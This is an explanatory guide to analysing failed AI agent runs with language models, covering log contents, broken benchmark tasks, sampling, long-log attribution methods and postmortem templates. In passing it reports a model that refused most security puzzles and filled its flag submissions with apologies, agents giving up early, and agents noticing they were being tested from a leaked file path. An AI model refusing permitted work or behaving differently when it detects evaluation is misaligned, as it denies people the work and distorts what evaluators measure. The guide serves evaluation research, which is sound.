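# Using language models to analyse failures in AI agent logs

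## What agent logs record and why pass rates do not explain failures

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop: it picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and picks the next action. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check at the end, and usually publish only the pass rate, the share of attempts that passed. A log records what the agent did during an attempt. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, noted when it released a log analysis tool in 2025 that one log can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Hardly anyone reads that much text for every failed attempt, so researchers use language models to do much of the reading. The models describe why each attempt failed, group the descriptions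 into recurring types of failure, and count how often each type occurs.

Log analysis, as the term is used here, covers only finished runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and six other institutions, distinguishes it from scanning in real time, while the agent is still running. A real-time monitor has to judge an unfinished log fast enough to stop the agent, whereas an analyst of a finished run has the ending, the score and time to reread.

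### What a log contains

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the log is the full record of that run. Some researchers call the log a transcript, trace or trajectory. The lines below come from an invented run in which the agent has to recover a "flag", a secret string that proves it solved a security puzzle.

| Line | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | metadata | task "badge", run 3 of 5, submission limit 1 |
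| 2 | task instruction | Find the flag in badge.jpg and submit it. |
| 3 | model message | Image files often carry text in their metadata. I will read that first. |
| 4 | tool call | bash: exiftool badge.jpg |
| 5 | tool output | exiftool: command not found |
| 6 | model message | I will search the file for readable text instead. |
| 7 | tool call | bash: grep -a "flag{" badge.jpg |
| 8 | tool output | (empty) |
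| 9 | tool call | submit: flag{badge} |
| 10 | tool output | incorrect |
| 11 | score | fail |

Lines 3 to 5 form one step, which is an action by the agent and its result. Lines 6 to 8 form a second step, and lines 9 and 10 form a third. The scaffold, not the model, ran the commands. The scaffold is the software around the model that manages its calls, its tools and the text it is given at each step.

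Real logs are far longer but have the same parts. Dubois and colleagues list the model's inputs, responses and tool calls, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision too, because graders also make mistakes. The invented log does not meet this standard, because it lacks the correct flag, which a reader would need to check line 10. It also lacks a list of the software on the machine, so a reader cannot know what else was missing besides exiftool.

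The model's messages may not show its reasoning either. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) studied nine anonymised models and found that one left more than three quarters of its commentary messages empty. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) count reasoning as logged only where the agent explicitly exposed it. They warn that a detailed log may still lack the evidence needed for a given claim. *Transect* (2026) describes a pipeline for analysing long evaluations, but what a reviewer can inspect with it is limited by which events and token counts the original software recorded.

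### One verdict, several causes

The benchmark records the invented run as a "fail". It would also record a fail if the model had found the metadata and misread it, declined to attempt a hacking puzzle, or submitted the right flag and been graded against a wrong answer key. Only the misreading would be evidence that the model lacks the skill being tested.

Refusals can account for a large share of failures. AISI ran nine models on 71 security puzzles, ten times per puzzle, and examined the 6,390 resulting logs. About 30% of the logs from one model, "B4", were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those logs were variants of an apology for not complying. B4 usually entered the apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. The runs with these refusals had all been counted as failures. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether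 B4 was able to solve tasks it had never attempted. Other models made an initial attempt and then stopped, declaring the puzzle impossible or asking for help from a user who was not there. Those logs are harder to classify because a model may give up when it is unwilling, when it is unable, or when the prompt is poorly worded.

Pass rates also hide broken tasks. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, where an agent plays a customer-service clerk for an airline, and found errors or ambiguities in 25. In nine the expected answer contradicted the written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Averaged over 13 models, pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five runs at a task, was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, which implies about 1.6% on the flawed half. A result so close to zero mostly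 reflects flaws in the benchmark, although the models would surely have failed some of those tasks even if they had been repaired, since they scored only 40% on the sound ones.

Missing tools and faulty scoring have similar effects. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which errors in tool use account for more than half of failed tasks, and a scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to deal with these external causes first, because they confound any measurement of the model's abilities.

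### The InterCode case

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) describes how log analysis led to a repair that raised an agent's solve rate. The researchers applied Docent, Transluce's log-analysis tool, to agent runs on InterCode, a set of security puzzles below university level. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of its runs, with five runs on each of 79 tasks. The researchers used Docent to group the reasons why the agent got stuck. Many of these were missing programs, so they used it again to group those by program. They then installed eight system packages (including exiftool) and six Python packages, switched on network access and ran the agent again. The solve rate rose to 78%, which means that about 30% fewer runs failed, with no change to the model.

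In its short announcement, Transluce attributes the 9.4-point gain to the added packages alone. The full write-up also lists network access among the changes, and at least one task needed it. The agent couldn't download a required file without a connection, and solved the task reliably once it had one. The gain is therefore the combined effect of all the changes, and Meng and colleagues give no separate figure for the packages.

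Eleven tasks scored zero in all five runs, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Four were broken. Two of these had wrong answer keys, one because an internet address had changed owner since the question was written, and the other two required looking at an image, which the scaffold did not support. Of the remaining seven, GPT-4o solved five after the researchers gave it a hint or edited its code. In one of these, its original mistake was a model error: it had read octal numbers as decimal. It failed the last two even with hints. Counting a task as solvable with a hint is generous, because the hint gives away part of the solution, but it still separates those five tasks from the two that seem to have been beyond the model.

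GPT-4o is an old model. A current agent may well notice a missing package and install it or write a substitute, so the result does not show how much a current agent would gain. The case is still useful because the researchers acted on their diagnosis from the logs and measured what changed.

### The two practices behind the method

Software companies have written postmortems of outages for years. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large systems, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root cause or causes and the follow-up actions. Engineers must have kept the key data from the incident, the root cause must be deep enough, and senior colleagues must review the draft. Google says an unreviewed postmortem might as well not exist. It also wants postmortems to be blameless, partly so that people will be candid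 and partly because blaming a person doesn't identify a system to fix. That rule also works well for agents, where "the model was careless" is an easy and often useless diagnosis. For an agent, a postmortem is a short written account of why one run failed, with evidence from its log. The root cause is the fault in the model, scaffold or task whose repair would have prevented the failure.

Agent failures are harder to analyse than conventional software failures because the analyst may have little beyond the log and the task files. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models and conventional software logs, notes that engineers rarely rely on logs alone and combine them with performance metrics, past incidents and the code. The review also lists hallucination, a model's confident invention of things its input does not support, among the risks of automating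 log analysis.

The grouping and counting come from social research, where "coding" means labelling passages of text, not programming. Open coding is writing free-text notes on what a passage contains, with no fixed categories. Axial coding groups those notes into named categories. *Medication supply chain resilience during disasters* uses a fuller version from the sociologists Strauss and Corbin, in which the researcher also works out how the categories relate by asking why something happened, when, and with what results. The researcher records the categories in a codebook, with definitions, rules for inclusion and examples. For *Consumer-expressed needs concerning age-friendly products in China*, a 2026 study, two trained coders independently read all 8,849 product reviews in batches of about 200. They wrote down 477 initial concepts, condensed them into 28 categories, and rechecked the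 reviews they had already coded whenever they changed a definition. An LLM coder, a language model prompted to assign codes to logs, takes over the reading, but it doesn't include the rechecking or a second independent reading unless somebody builds them in.

The two traditions also have different standards of evidence. A postmortem makes a causal claim about one event, so it requires proof that a particular fault caused the failure. In coding, a label must mean the same thing in every log. An LLM coder could apply the label "missing tool" with perfect consistency to every log that contains the words "command not found", even when the agent recovered from that error and failed for another reason.

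### Four products of an analysis

The simplest output is an account of one run. For the invented log, the account might be that the agent tried to read the image's metadata but lacked the program to do so, then ran one text search and guessed.

Failure attribution is the narrower task of naming the agent or step responsible for a failure. The usual target is the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If the flag is in the metadata, the natural candidate is the exiftool step, although the agent acted reasonably there. Its guess was foolish, but by then it could hardly have made a better one. Somebody who wants to improve the model might instead point to lines 6 to 8, where a short Python script would have read the metadata without exiftool. An entirely accurate account of a failure can therefore leave open where the error occurred.

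From many accounts an analyst can draw up a list of failure types, such as "missing program", "refusal" or "unsupported guess". One good example is enough to justify a type's place on the list, which also means that the list gives no idea of how common the type is. For that the analyst needs a count, and a count depends on the errors of whoever or whatever did the coding. Precision and recall describe those errors:

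$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{flagged cases that are real}}{\text{all flagged cases}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{real cases that are flagged}}{\text{all real cases}}$$

In the τ-Bench study, Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 the logs of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, and had it decide whether the task itself was at fault. It flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had judged flawed by hand, which gives a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.66. This is very good for finding tasks that a person should check, but poor for estimating how many tasks are broken, because GPT-5 flagged 70% of them and the researchers judged only 50% to be flawed.

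Both measures require someone to know which cases are real. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched theirs on 40. When human readers disagree this much, researchers often report agreement between readers instead, for instance as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

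## Choosing and preparing the logs

An analysis usually starts with logs that somebody has already collected and a score that looks odd. Dubois and colleagues, whose guide appeared in April 2026, divide the work into seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the logs into a database.
3. Explore them, by hand and with simple tools.
4. Turn the general purpose into a question about signals that a log can contain.
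5. Build a scanner, which is any automatic check on logs, from a text search to an LLM coder.
6. Validate the scanner against labels from people.
7. Use the results, either to fix something at once or as data for statistics.

The first four steps are preparation. So is one decision from the fifth, namely how much of each log the LLM coder will see.

### The question and the database

The guide's running example uses Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles. The researchers ran agents on each puzzle ten times and wanted to know whether anything had invalidated the scores. They first listed the test conditions: up to 2.5 million tokens per run, unlimited submissions, a machine with Bash and Python, and agents that were not explicitly told this was an evaluation. These conditions affect how an analyst should read a log. For example, a wrong flag does no harm when the agent can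 submit again, but it ended the invented "badge" run, which allowed only one submission.

A broad question such as "Why did the agent fail?" is enough to start reading the logs. After some reading, the question should become more specific, something like "Did runs fail because tools were missing?", with "command not found" as the signal to look for.

The database needs a row for each run, with the task, model, score, length, errors and final status, so that the analyst can filter and group runs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool for this that can analyse thousands of logs in parallel. As an example, Dubois and colleagues used it to assemble 1,247 logs from four models. They dropped empty and incomplete runs, gave scores and metadata the same names throughout, and checked that each model had the same number of runs on each evaluation.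 Without that last check, a failure type could look common only because the model prone to it had more runs.

"Incomplete" needs a careful definition. A log that stops halfway because the machine crashed is weak evidence about the agent. But a run that stops because the agent used up its token budget is a real failure, and often an informative one, because agents that go round in circles tend to end that way. An analyst who deletes both kinds of run will lose many examples of this looping. Counting the deleted runs by model and by reason also helps, since a model whose actions often crash the machine will otherwise look better than it is.

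### Reading a sample by hand

A random sample of logs shows what is common, but a targeted sample reveals problems faster. Dubois and colleagues suggest targeting both passes and fails, short and long logs, and tasks where repeated runs had different outcomes. They also suggest looking at runs that met tool errors or stopped near a token or message limit, and at successes with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. Some logs need to be read in full, while for others it is enough to read the beginning and end, or about five messages on either side of an event.

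Text searches help, but they don't replace reading the logs. The researchers found some refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", then found others by hand that contained none of these words, so they built an LLM coder to identify refusals.

The size of a random sample depends on how rare a failure the analyst wants to catch. If a type of failure occurs in a share $p$ of all logs, the probability that at least one of $n$ random logs contains it is

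$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 50 logs has about a 92% chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) of including at least one example of a failure type that occurs in 5% of logs. If the type occurs in 1% of logs, the chance falls to about 39%, and the analyst would need roughly 300 logs to raise it to 95%.

The formula also applies when a failure never appears in the sample. If 100 randomly chosen logs contain no instance of it, solving $(1-p)^{100}=0.05$ gives a 95% upper bound of $p\approx0.03$, so the failure could still affect up to about 3% of runs.

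Both results assume that the reader never misses the failure. If the reader notices it only half the time, the upper bound is about 6%, not 3%. They also assume that the logs are independent, which is often false. A wrong answer key spoils every run of its task, so 50 logs from ten tasks, with five runs each, give only ten independent chances to find one. If 5% of tasks have a wrong key, the chance of seeing one falls from 92% to about 40% ($1-0.95^{10}$). It is therefore better to read one run from each of many tasks before reading a second run from any. This arithmetic doesn't apply to a targeted sample, which can't be used to estimate how common a failure is.

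### Long logs and accuracy

The simplest choice is to give the model the whole log. No information is lost before the analysis if the log fits in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. But models tend to overlook parts of a long input, and Dubois and colleagues list the effect of log length on a scanner's reliability as an open question.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods of failure attribution on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which annotators have marked the decisive step. The paper's own method did best at every log length. With GLM-5.2, it identified the exact step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130 steps. Some of this fall occurs because a longer log offers more wrong answers. A blind guess is right one time in 20 on a 20-step log and one time in 80 on an 80-step log. Long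 logs probably also come from harder tasks.

On the longest quarter of logs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models lost more accuracy at finding the first error than at judging individual steps, which suggests that searching is a large part of the difficulty. Accuracy may not decline steadily as logs get longer, however. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relation between token count and accuracy on machine-generated Who&When logs, though very long logs from the hand-built systems were harder. That test used a small model, Qwen-7B, and mostly short logs, only 31 of which exceeded 2,000 tokens.

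Most benchmark logs are very short. Raj, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) report in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that logs in the machine-generated part of Who&When have a median length of 2,400 tokens. They built MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, because existing benchmarks had so few logs of that size. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, both on MegaRCA-Mix and on two other benchmarks with fairly long logs. Accuracy measured on short logs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on logs of 200,000 tokens, and probably overestimates it.

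### Ways to fit a long log to a model

**Chunks.** The analyst can cut the log into pieces and have the model read each one separately. A cut should never fall between a tool call and its output. Reading the pieces separately makes the model lose the connections between them. In the "badge" run, the agent's guess at line 9 looks merely foolish to a model that hasn't read line 5, which shows that a program is missing. Deng and colleagues reduce this loss by giving the model one segment in full together with summaries of all the others. When they treated each log as a single piece instead, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. Even with segments, the annotated step reached the final round of judgement in only 83.2% of logs, and in the rest the model could no longer choose it.

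**Selected messages.** A coder looking for missing programs needs only the tool outputs, and one looking for signs that an agent gave up early may need only the last ten messages. Filtering makes the analysis cheaper, but the coder can't see anything the filter removes. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. The researchers discovered this only later. An analyst who had kept just the model's own messages could have seen it suggest that it was being tested, but not the file path that prompted this.

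A filter can also select steps that look suspicious. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a small trained model to pick out these steps and their surrounding context before a language model reads anything. Across six attribution methods on Who&When, this raised step accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average and reduced token use. The obvious weakness is omissions, since a check that the agent never ran leaves no step to flag.

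To make **summaries of summaries**, a model condenses each part of the log, then condenses the results until they fit in the context window. *TraceSIR* (2026) condenses any content longer than 100 words or 1,000 characters. Summaries lose exact values, and agents' mistakes often involve exact values. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a film ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. Another agent then put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and counted five shared films between two lists when the answer was six. A summary that said only that the two rankings were compared would be accurate but hide the mistake. Deng and colleagues guard against this by restoring the detailed content of every step still under suspicion before the model makes its final choice.

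In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) convert each step of a log into a record with fixed fields for its purpose, reasoning, action, and signals such as confidence or an intention to stop. They link the records into a graph of which steps depend on which. Separate prompts then check for particular faults, such as an action that doesn't match its stated purpose, and a final prompt chooses among the faults found. On 303 runs into which the researchers had inserted failures, GPT-4o found the exact step where the failure occurred 30.0% of the time with this system and 2.1% of the time when it read the whole log at once.

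That comparison favours the system, because the inserted failures and the checks come from the same list of failure types. On Who&When, with GPT-5.1 and without the correct answer, the system only matched a plain step-by-step reading on the machine-generated logs, at 25.4% each, and did slightly worse on the hand-built ones. It was also slow on long logs, taking 242 model calls and about 12 minutes for a 120-step run. More generally, the system is likely to miss a failure that has no matching field or check.

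**A second agent can query the log files**, searching them on disk and opening the parts it needs. This suits very long logs, but the agent may stop as soon as it has a plausible explanation. To counter this, Raj and colleagues told the agent, over three further turns, to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it had not yet examined. On MegaRCA-Mix, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider gave 0.479. But with GPT-5.5, both instructions raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. The extra searching also did not improve Opus 4.8's score on the third of MegaRCA-Mix with the largest logs.

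The agent misses whatever it doesn't open, which can be most of the log. On TRAIL, a benchmark with a median log of 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 had read only about 24,000 different tokens by the end of the extended search. On the short logs in Who&When, the extra turns lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because it had already read everything and the prompts only pushed it to change its answer.

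For logs of a few thousand tokens, a sensible default is to have the model read the whole log at once. For logs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the better-supported methods are to give the model one segment at a time with summaries of the rest, or to use an agent that searches the log repeatedly. The evidence for using segments comes from much shorter logs, so an analyst should try both methods on a few logs that someone has read by hand.

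### Adding context

Enrichment means adding material from outside the log, such as the reference solution, the score, the grader's output or documentation for the agent's tools. Without the reference solution, it is hard for a coder to distinguish a clever method from a forbidden shortcut.

The benefit of a reference answer varies. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3% for an agent that queried the logs. Bi and colleagues saw accuracy fall by one or two points in the runs with inserted failures. The inserted failures included loops and premature stops, which a model can probably recognise without knowing the answer. A reference answer can also mislead when it is wrong, as the answer keys of two InterCode tasks were.

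Descriptions of the agent and its tools seem to matter more. When Chen and colleagues removed the task instruction, the agents' prompts and tool lists, and the system's documentation and code, step accuracy fell from 30% to 23%.

### What a log may lack

Some gaps in a log cannot be filled after the run. If a model's reasoning is hidden, the real mistake may be in that reasoning and show up only several steps later, so Raj and colleagues describe their results as attribution over the observable record. Logs also commonly omit the state of the machine. For example, a log may show that the agent edited a file but not what the file contained. For MegaRCA-Mix, the researchers kept files from the test machine, the configuration and the grader's output, and their analysis agent needed them. Its first reading caught 5% of the benchmark's own defects, and one more turn of searching raised that to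 50% with no false alarms, though the test covered only 50 runs.

In systems with several agents, the usual gap is what each agent was given to read. TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, measures how much this matters. It contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. To collect them, the researchers placed a small program between each system and its language model, and it copied every request and response without altering the agents. Experts then marked the responsible component and the decisive step. The researchers gave the same analysis method either the full logs or reduced versions:

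| What the model could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Without descriptions of task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline result is that full logs improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is a relative figure. With full logs, the method chose the correct step in 30% of cases, up from 17%, so it was still wrong in seven cases out of ten. The gain is large, though, and most of it comes from including the agents' inputs. If an agent ignored a fact, a reader who sees only its outputs cannot tell whether it overlooked the fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the outputs that the benchmark provides.

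In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a log carry the evidence needed to find a fault. They generated runs in which one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record, later components process it correctly, and a final check fails. With the full log, five recent models found the faulty step in 34% to 97% of cases. When the logs kept only a conservative set of fields compatible with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording software activity, the models still recognised nearly every failed run, but none found the faulty step in more than 0.5% of cases. Removing only the content of the decisions reduced accuracy to zero. These are synthetic runs with one kind of fault, so the exact numbers will not apply to other logs. When Zhu and Pu repeated the comparison on TraceElephant, accuracy was 10% to 24% with full logs and zero with the content blanked out.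 They had shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which may be why newer models did no better there than those in the original study.

A model may blame a particular step even when the log lacks the evidence to identify it. Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs whose faults began at different steps but whose visible logs were identical, and told the models that they could answer "insufficient evidence". On the more detailed of these logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Asking the models to rule out rival explanations before answering lowered GPT-5.5's rate to 38.9% but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. Anyone who still controls the logging should therefore save the exact input of every model call. An analyst with older logs can at least list the missing fields and avoid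 questions that depend on them.

### The cost of a pass

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 logs of 200,000 tokens each. Reading every log once takes 200 million input tokens, which cost $400 at $2 per million. If the analyst has 15 failure codes and asks about each in a separate prompt, the model reads every log 15 times.

| Design | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 codes in one prompt | 200 million | $400 |
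| One prompt per code | 3 billion | $6,000 |
| One prompt per code, with caching | 3 billion, of which 2.8 billion cached | $960 |
| One prompt per code, random 200 runs, no caching | 600 million | $1,200 |

Caching means the provider stores text it has just processed and charges less when it receives the same text again. In the table, cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, so each log is charged at full price once and at a tenth of that price 14 times. The discount applies only if the log comes before the question in the prompt, because caches match text from the beginning. It also depends on the analyst asking all 15 questions before the cache expires. The $2 and the discount are assumptions and would need replacing with the provider's current rates. The calculations leave out the cost of the model's answers and any reasoning the provider bills for.

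It is unclear whether using a separate prompt for each behaviour is worth the money. Dubois and colleagues cite work in which splitting up the criteria made judgements more accurate, but they list whether to check for one behaviour or several at a time as an open question. They also recommend small trials, so that a flaw in the prompt shows up early and at little cost. In their example, they ran the scanner on ten logs, then on ten more, keeping the first results.

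An agent that queries the files can cost far more than these estimates. On TRAIL, Raj and colleagues paid an average of $1.59 per log for a single diagnosis by Opus 4.8, at published rates, although one pass over a typical TRAIL log would cost about $0.20 at $2 per million tokens. A more expensive model and billed reasoning would account for some of the difference, and the agent also resends what it has already read with each new request. The extended search cost $3.43 per log and raised the score from 0.482 to 0.543. Four independent diagnoses with a majority vote cost $6.52 per log and scored 0.430, lower than a single diagnosis.

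## Writing a postmortem of one failed run

Once the logs are ready, a language model can write a postmortem of each failed run far faster than a person can. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research spent about 22 minutes annotating each of 170 failed runs for *AgentRx*, a system for diagnosing agent failures, although most of the runs had fewer than 40 steps. A model's postmortem may be well written, however, and still only describe how the run ended.

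### A refund of the wrong amount

In the invented run below, a customer-service agent has to refund a pair of headphones under the shop's current policy. The task files contain that policy, which dates from March 2026 and has no fee for opened items.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's message | Wants a refund for order 5512 |
| 2 | Look up the order | $150, delivered 4 May 2026 |
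| 3 | Search the help pages for "refund policy" | Two hits: "Refund policy (2024)" and "Refund policy (March 2026)" |
| 4 | Open "Refund policy (2024)" | "Opened items: 20% restocking fee" |
| 5 | Ask whether the box was opened | Yes |
| 6 | Check the warehouse record | Headphones received |
| 7 | Check for earlier refunds | None |
| 8 | Look up the payment method | Card |
| 9 | Calculate the refund | 150 − 30 = 120 |
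| 10 | Tell the customer the amount | Customer accepts |
| 11 | Issue the refund | "Refund of $120 issued" |
| 12 | Close the case | Closed |

The checker expects a refund of $150, finds $120 and records a fail. A poor postmortem might read:

> The agent issued the wrong refund at step 11 ("Refund of $120 issued") without first verifying the amount. The fix is to tell the agent to double-check every refund.

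The agent did issue the wrong refund at step 11, but this postmortem only adds a step number and a criticism of the agent to the checker's verdict. The fix would probably fail too, because an agent that double-checks the amount against the 2024 policy will get $120 again.

### From the log to a draft

A better procedure has seven parts:

1. Give the model the task, the log and the checker's verdict, including the expected and actual values. Add the reference material if there is any.
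2. Have it write a timeline of the run.
3. Have it name the visible symptom, then list earlier steps that could have led to it.
4. Require a reference to the log for every factual claim.
5. Have it label anything it has inferred as an inference.
6. Ask for a fix that would remove the cause.
7. Check the references before anyone uses the postmortem.

The timeline should record what the agent saw and, where this differs, what was true at the time. This often requires data from outside the agent's messages. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark where agents plan journeys while simulated weather and traffic change, logs those changes alongside the agent's tool calls. An analyst can therefore tell which changes had taken effect when the agent made a query. For the refund, the timeline needs the date of the new policy, because without it step 4 looks like an ordinary lookup.

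The third instruction is the hardest to follow, because a mistake may have no visible effect until much later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that shows up only when later tests fail, so an analyst who inspects just the last few steps will miss it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a real run in which an agent was repairing a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. At step 7 the agent formed a theory about the bug, and its chance of success shrank as it pursued this theory over the next twenty or so steps. Two model judges attributed the failure to step 34, where the agent applied its fix, although by step 28 the run could no longer succeed. Judges based on GPT-6 attributed the failure to step 7.

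It helps to give the model a rule for choosing among the candidate causes. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of agents that carry out laboratory experiments, defines the cause as the earliest error that the agent did not correct and after which the run could no longer succeed, not the last visible symptom. If there are two causes, the analyst chooses the earlier one that would have been enough by itself to make the run fail.

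A literal reading of this rule puts the blame on step 11 of the refund run, because until then the agent could still have opened the newer policy and corrected the amount. Barke and colleagues' annotators looked for the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. That wording leads to step 4 and is safer to use in a prompt.

The condition about recovery rules out many failures that might otherwise be blamed. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents for web and file tasks, the annotators marked 295 failures, or nearly seven per run. In one run, the Who&When annotators had blamed step 3, where a browsing agent could not access a document. But the system recovered by handing the work to an agent that reads files, so Barke and colleagues blamed step 33, where that agent tried to open a file that did not exist.

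For each factual claim, the model should give a step number and a short exact quotation, so that a simple program can check whether those words occur at that step. No quotation can prove that something never happened, for example that the agent never opened the March 2026 policy, so for such claims the model should say which steps it searched. References should also lead to the log itself, not to a summary of it. Transluce warns in its documentation for Docent that each stage of an analysis can cite only the items passed directly into its prompt, not sources that earlier stages cited. So if one model summarises a log and another writes the postmortem, the second model also needs the relevant log lines.

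Some useful explanations can only be inferred. The refund log records that the agent opened the 2024 policy, but not why. If the prompt requires a reference for every statement and has no label for inferences, the model may leave the explanation out or attach a reference that doesn't support it.

A good postmortem of the refund run, which can also serve as a template, would look like this:

| Part | Entry |
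|---|---|
| Task and verdict | Refund order 5512 under the current policy. Expected $150, paid $120. |
| Symptom | The agent pays too little (step 11: "Refund of $120 issued"). |
| Cause | The agent opens an outdated policy (step 4: "Opened items: 20% restocking fee"). The March 2026 policy in the task files has no such fee. |
| Path to the symptom | The agent subtracts the fee (step 9: "150 − 30 = 120"), then quotes and pays that amount. |
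| Rival causes | Arithmetic error at step 9: no, the sum is correct under the 2024 policy. Current policy unavailable: no, it was among the hits at step 3. |
| Inference | The agent probably took the first hit without comparing dates. No message in steps 3 to 12 explains the choice. |
| Fix | Remove the 2024 page from the search results, or instruct the agent to open the most recent version. |

Whoever runs the help pages can remove the page, and whoever writes the agent's prompt can add the instruction. Removing the page is more certain to work in this shop, but only the instruction would help the agent elsewhere.

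### The analysis card

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released in June 2026, uses a similar procedure on a larger scale. Experts contributed the tasks from projects they had completed at work, and a run can last up to five hours. To find out why Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed on the public tasks, the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex the folder of files from each failed run and had it write an "analysis card" with five mandatory parts:

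1. **Conclusion:** a one-sentence verdict, an overall judgement (success, partial success or failure) and the single most important problem.
2. **Task description:** what the task asks for in plain language, with the main constraints and data about the run.
3. **What the agent did right,** with references to specific log entries.
4. **What the agent did wrong,** also with references, and with confirmed errors kept apart from uncertain or inferred causes.
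5. **Scoring:** the final score, its breakdown if available, the criteria that the grader seems to have applied, and a confidence rating.

Under the evidence rule, every claim on the card must cite a specific file and a field in that file. A reader can look up the reference quickly, but the field may hold a long message. A program could check an exact quotation more easily.

The fourth part separates two kinds of statement because they need different checks. Codex can confirm that a required file is missing from the output folder, but the claim that the agent didn't know the professional software is an inference from what it did, which may have other explanations. The record of successful steps in the third part helps to rule out other possible causes.

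Codex has to infer the grading criteria, which is the weak point. Many of the benchmark's graders first test a precondition, such as whether a cutting tool avoids a collision, and give a score of zero if it fails, however good the rest of the work is. A model without this information could find a small inaccuracy in the finished part and attribute the zero to that. Anyone who copies the card should supply the real criteria, if they are available, and add a timeline and a proposed fix, which the card lacks.

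The prompt also prohibits Codex from reading the full transcript of the run, which limits the cost of each card. Codex instead reads a shorter "interaction log", which Sun and colleagues consider a sufficient summary of the agent's behaviour. They don't describe comparing these cards with ones written from full transcripts, or having people check the cards.

This is risky because the detail that explains the failure may be only in the transcript. Suppose a summary of the refund run recorded step 4 as "agent consulted the refund policy" and left out the year. The earliest step that still looked suspicious would be the calculation at step 9. A model could then report a calculation error and cite a real field in a real file, so the evidence rule wouldn't catch the mistake. Errors it marked "confirmed" would have been checked only against the summary. Claims that the agent skipped a check are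 especially unreliable, since the agent may well have made the check and the summary left it out. The mistakes would also carry over into the second stage of the project, in which another model sorts the cards into failure types.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped with reduced logs, which is a reason to take this seriously, although the interaction log may retain more information than those logs did.

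To limit how much it reads, the model can start with the interaction log and open only the transcript passages around the steps it is about to identify as causes of the failure. If the log has 20,000 tokens and the transcript has 400,000, reading both takes 21 times as much input as reading the log alone. Reading the log and five transcript passages of 4,000 tokens each takes only twice as much.

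### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

IBM's AgentFixer (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) has two tools for finding the root causes of failures in systems where several agents pass work to one another. The first is a language model that reads the raw output of the model calls in the context of the workflow. It has to distinguish real failures from harmless text, such as error-handling code. In one 200 MB log, it reported that two agents had failed to add up the items in an Amazon shopping cart because they lacked the necessary tools. The researchers found that failure when they inspected the log.

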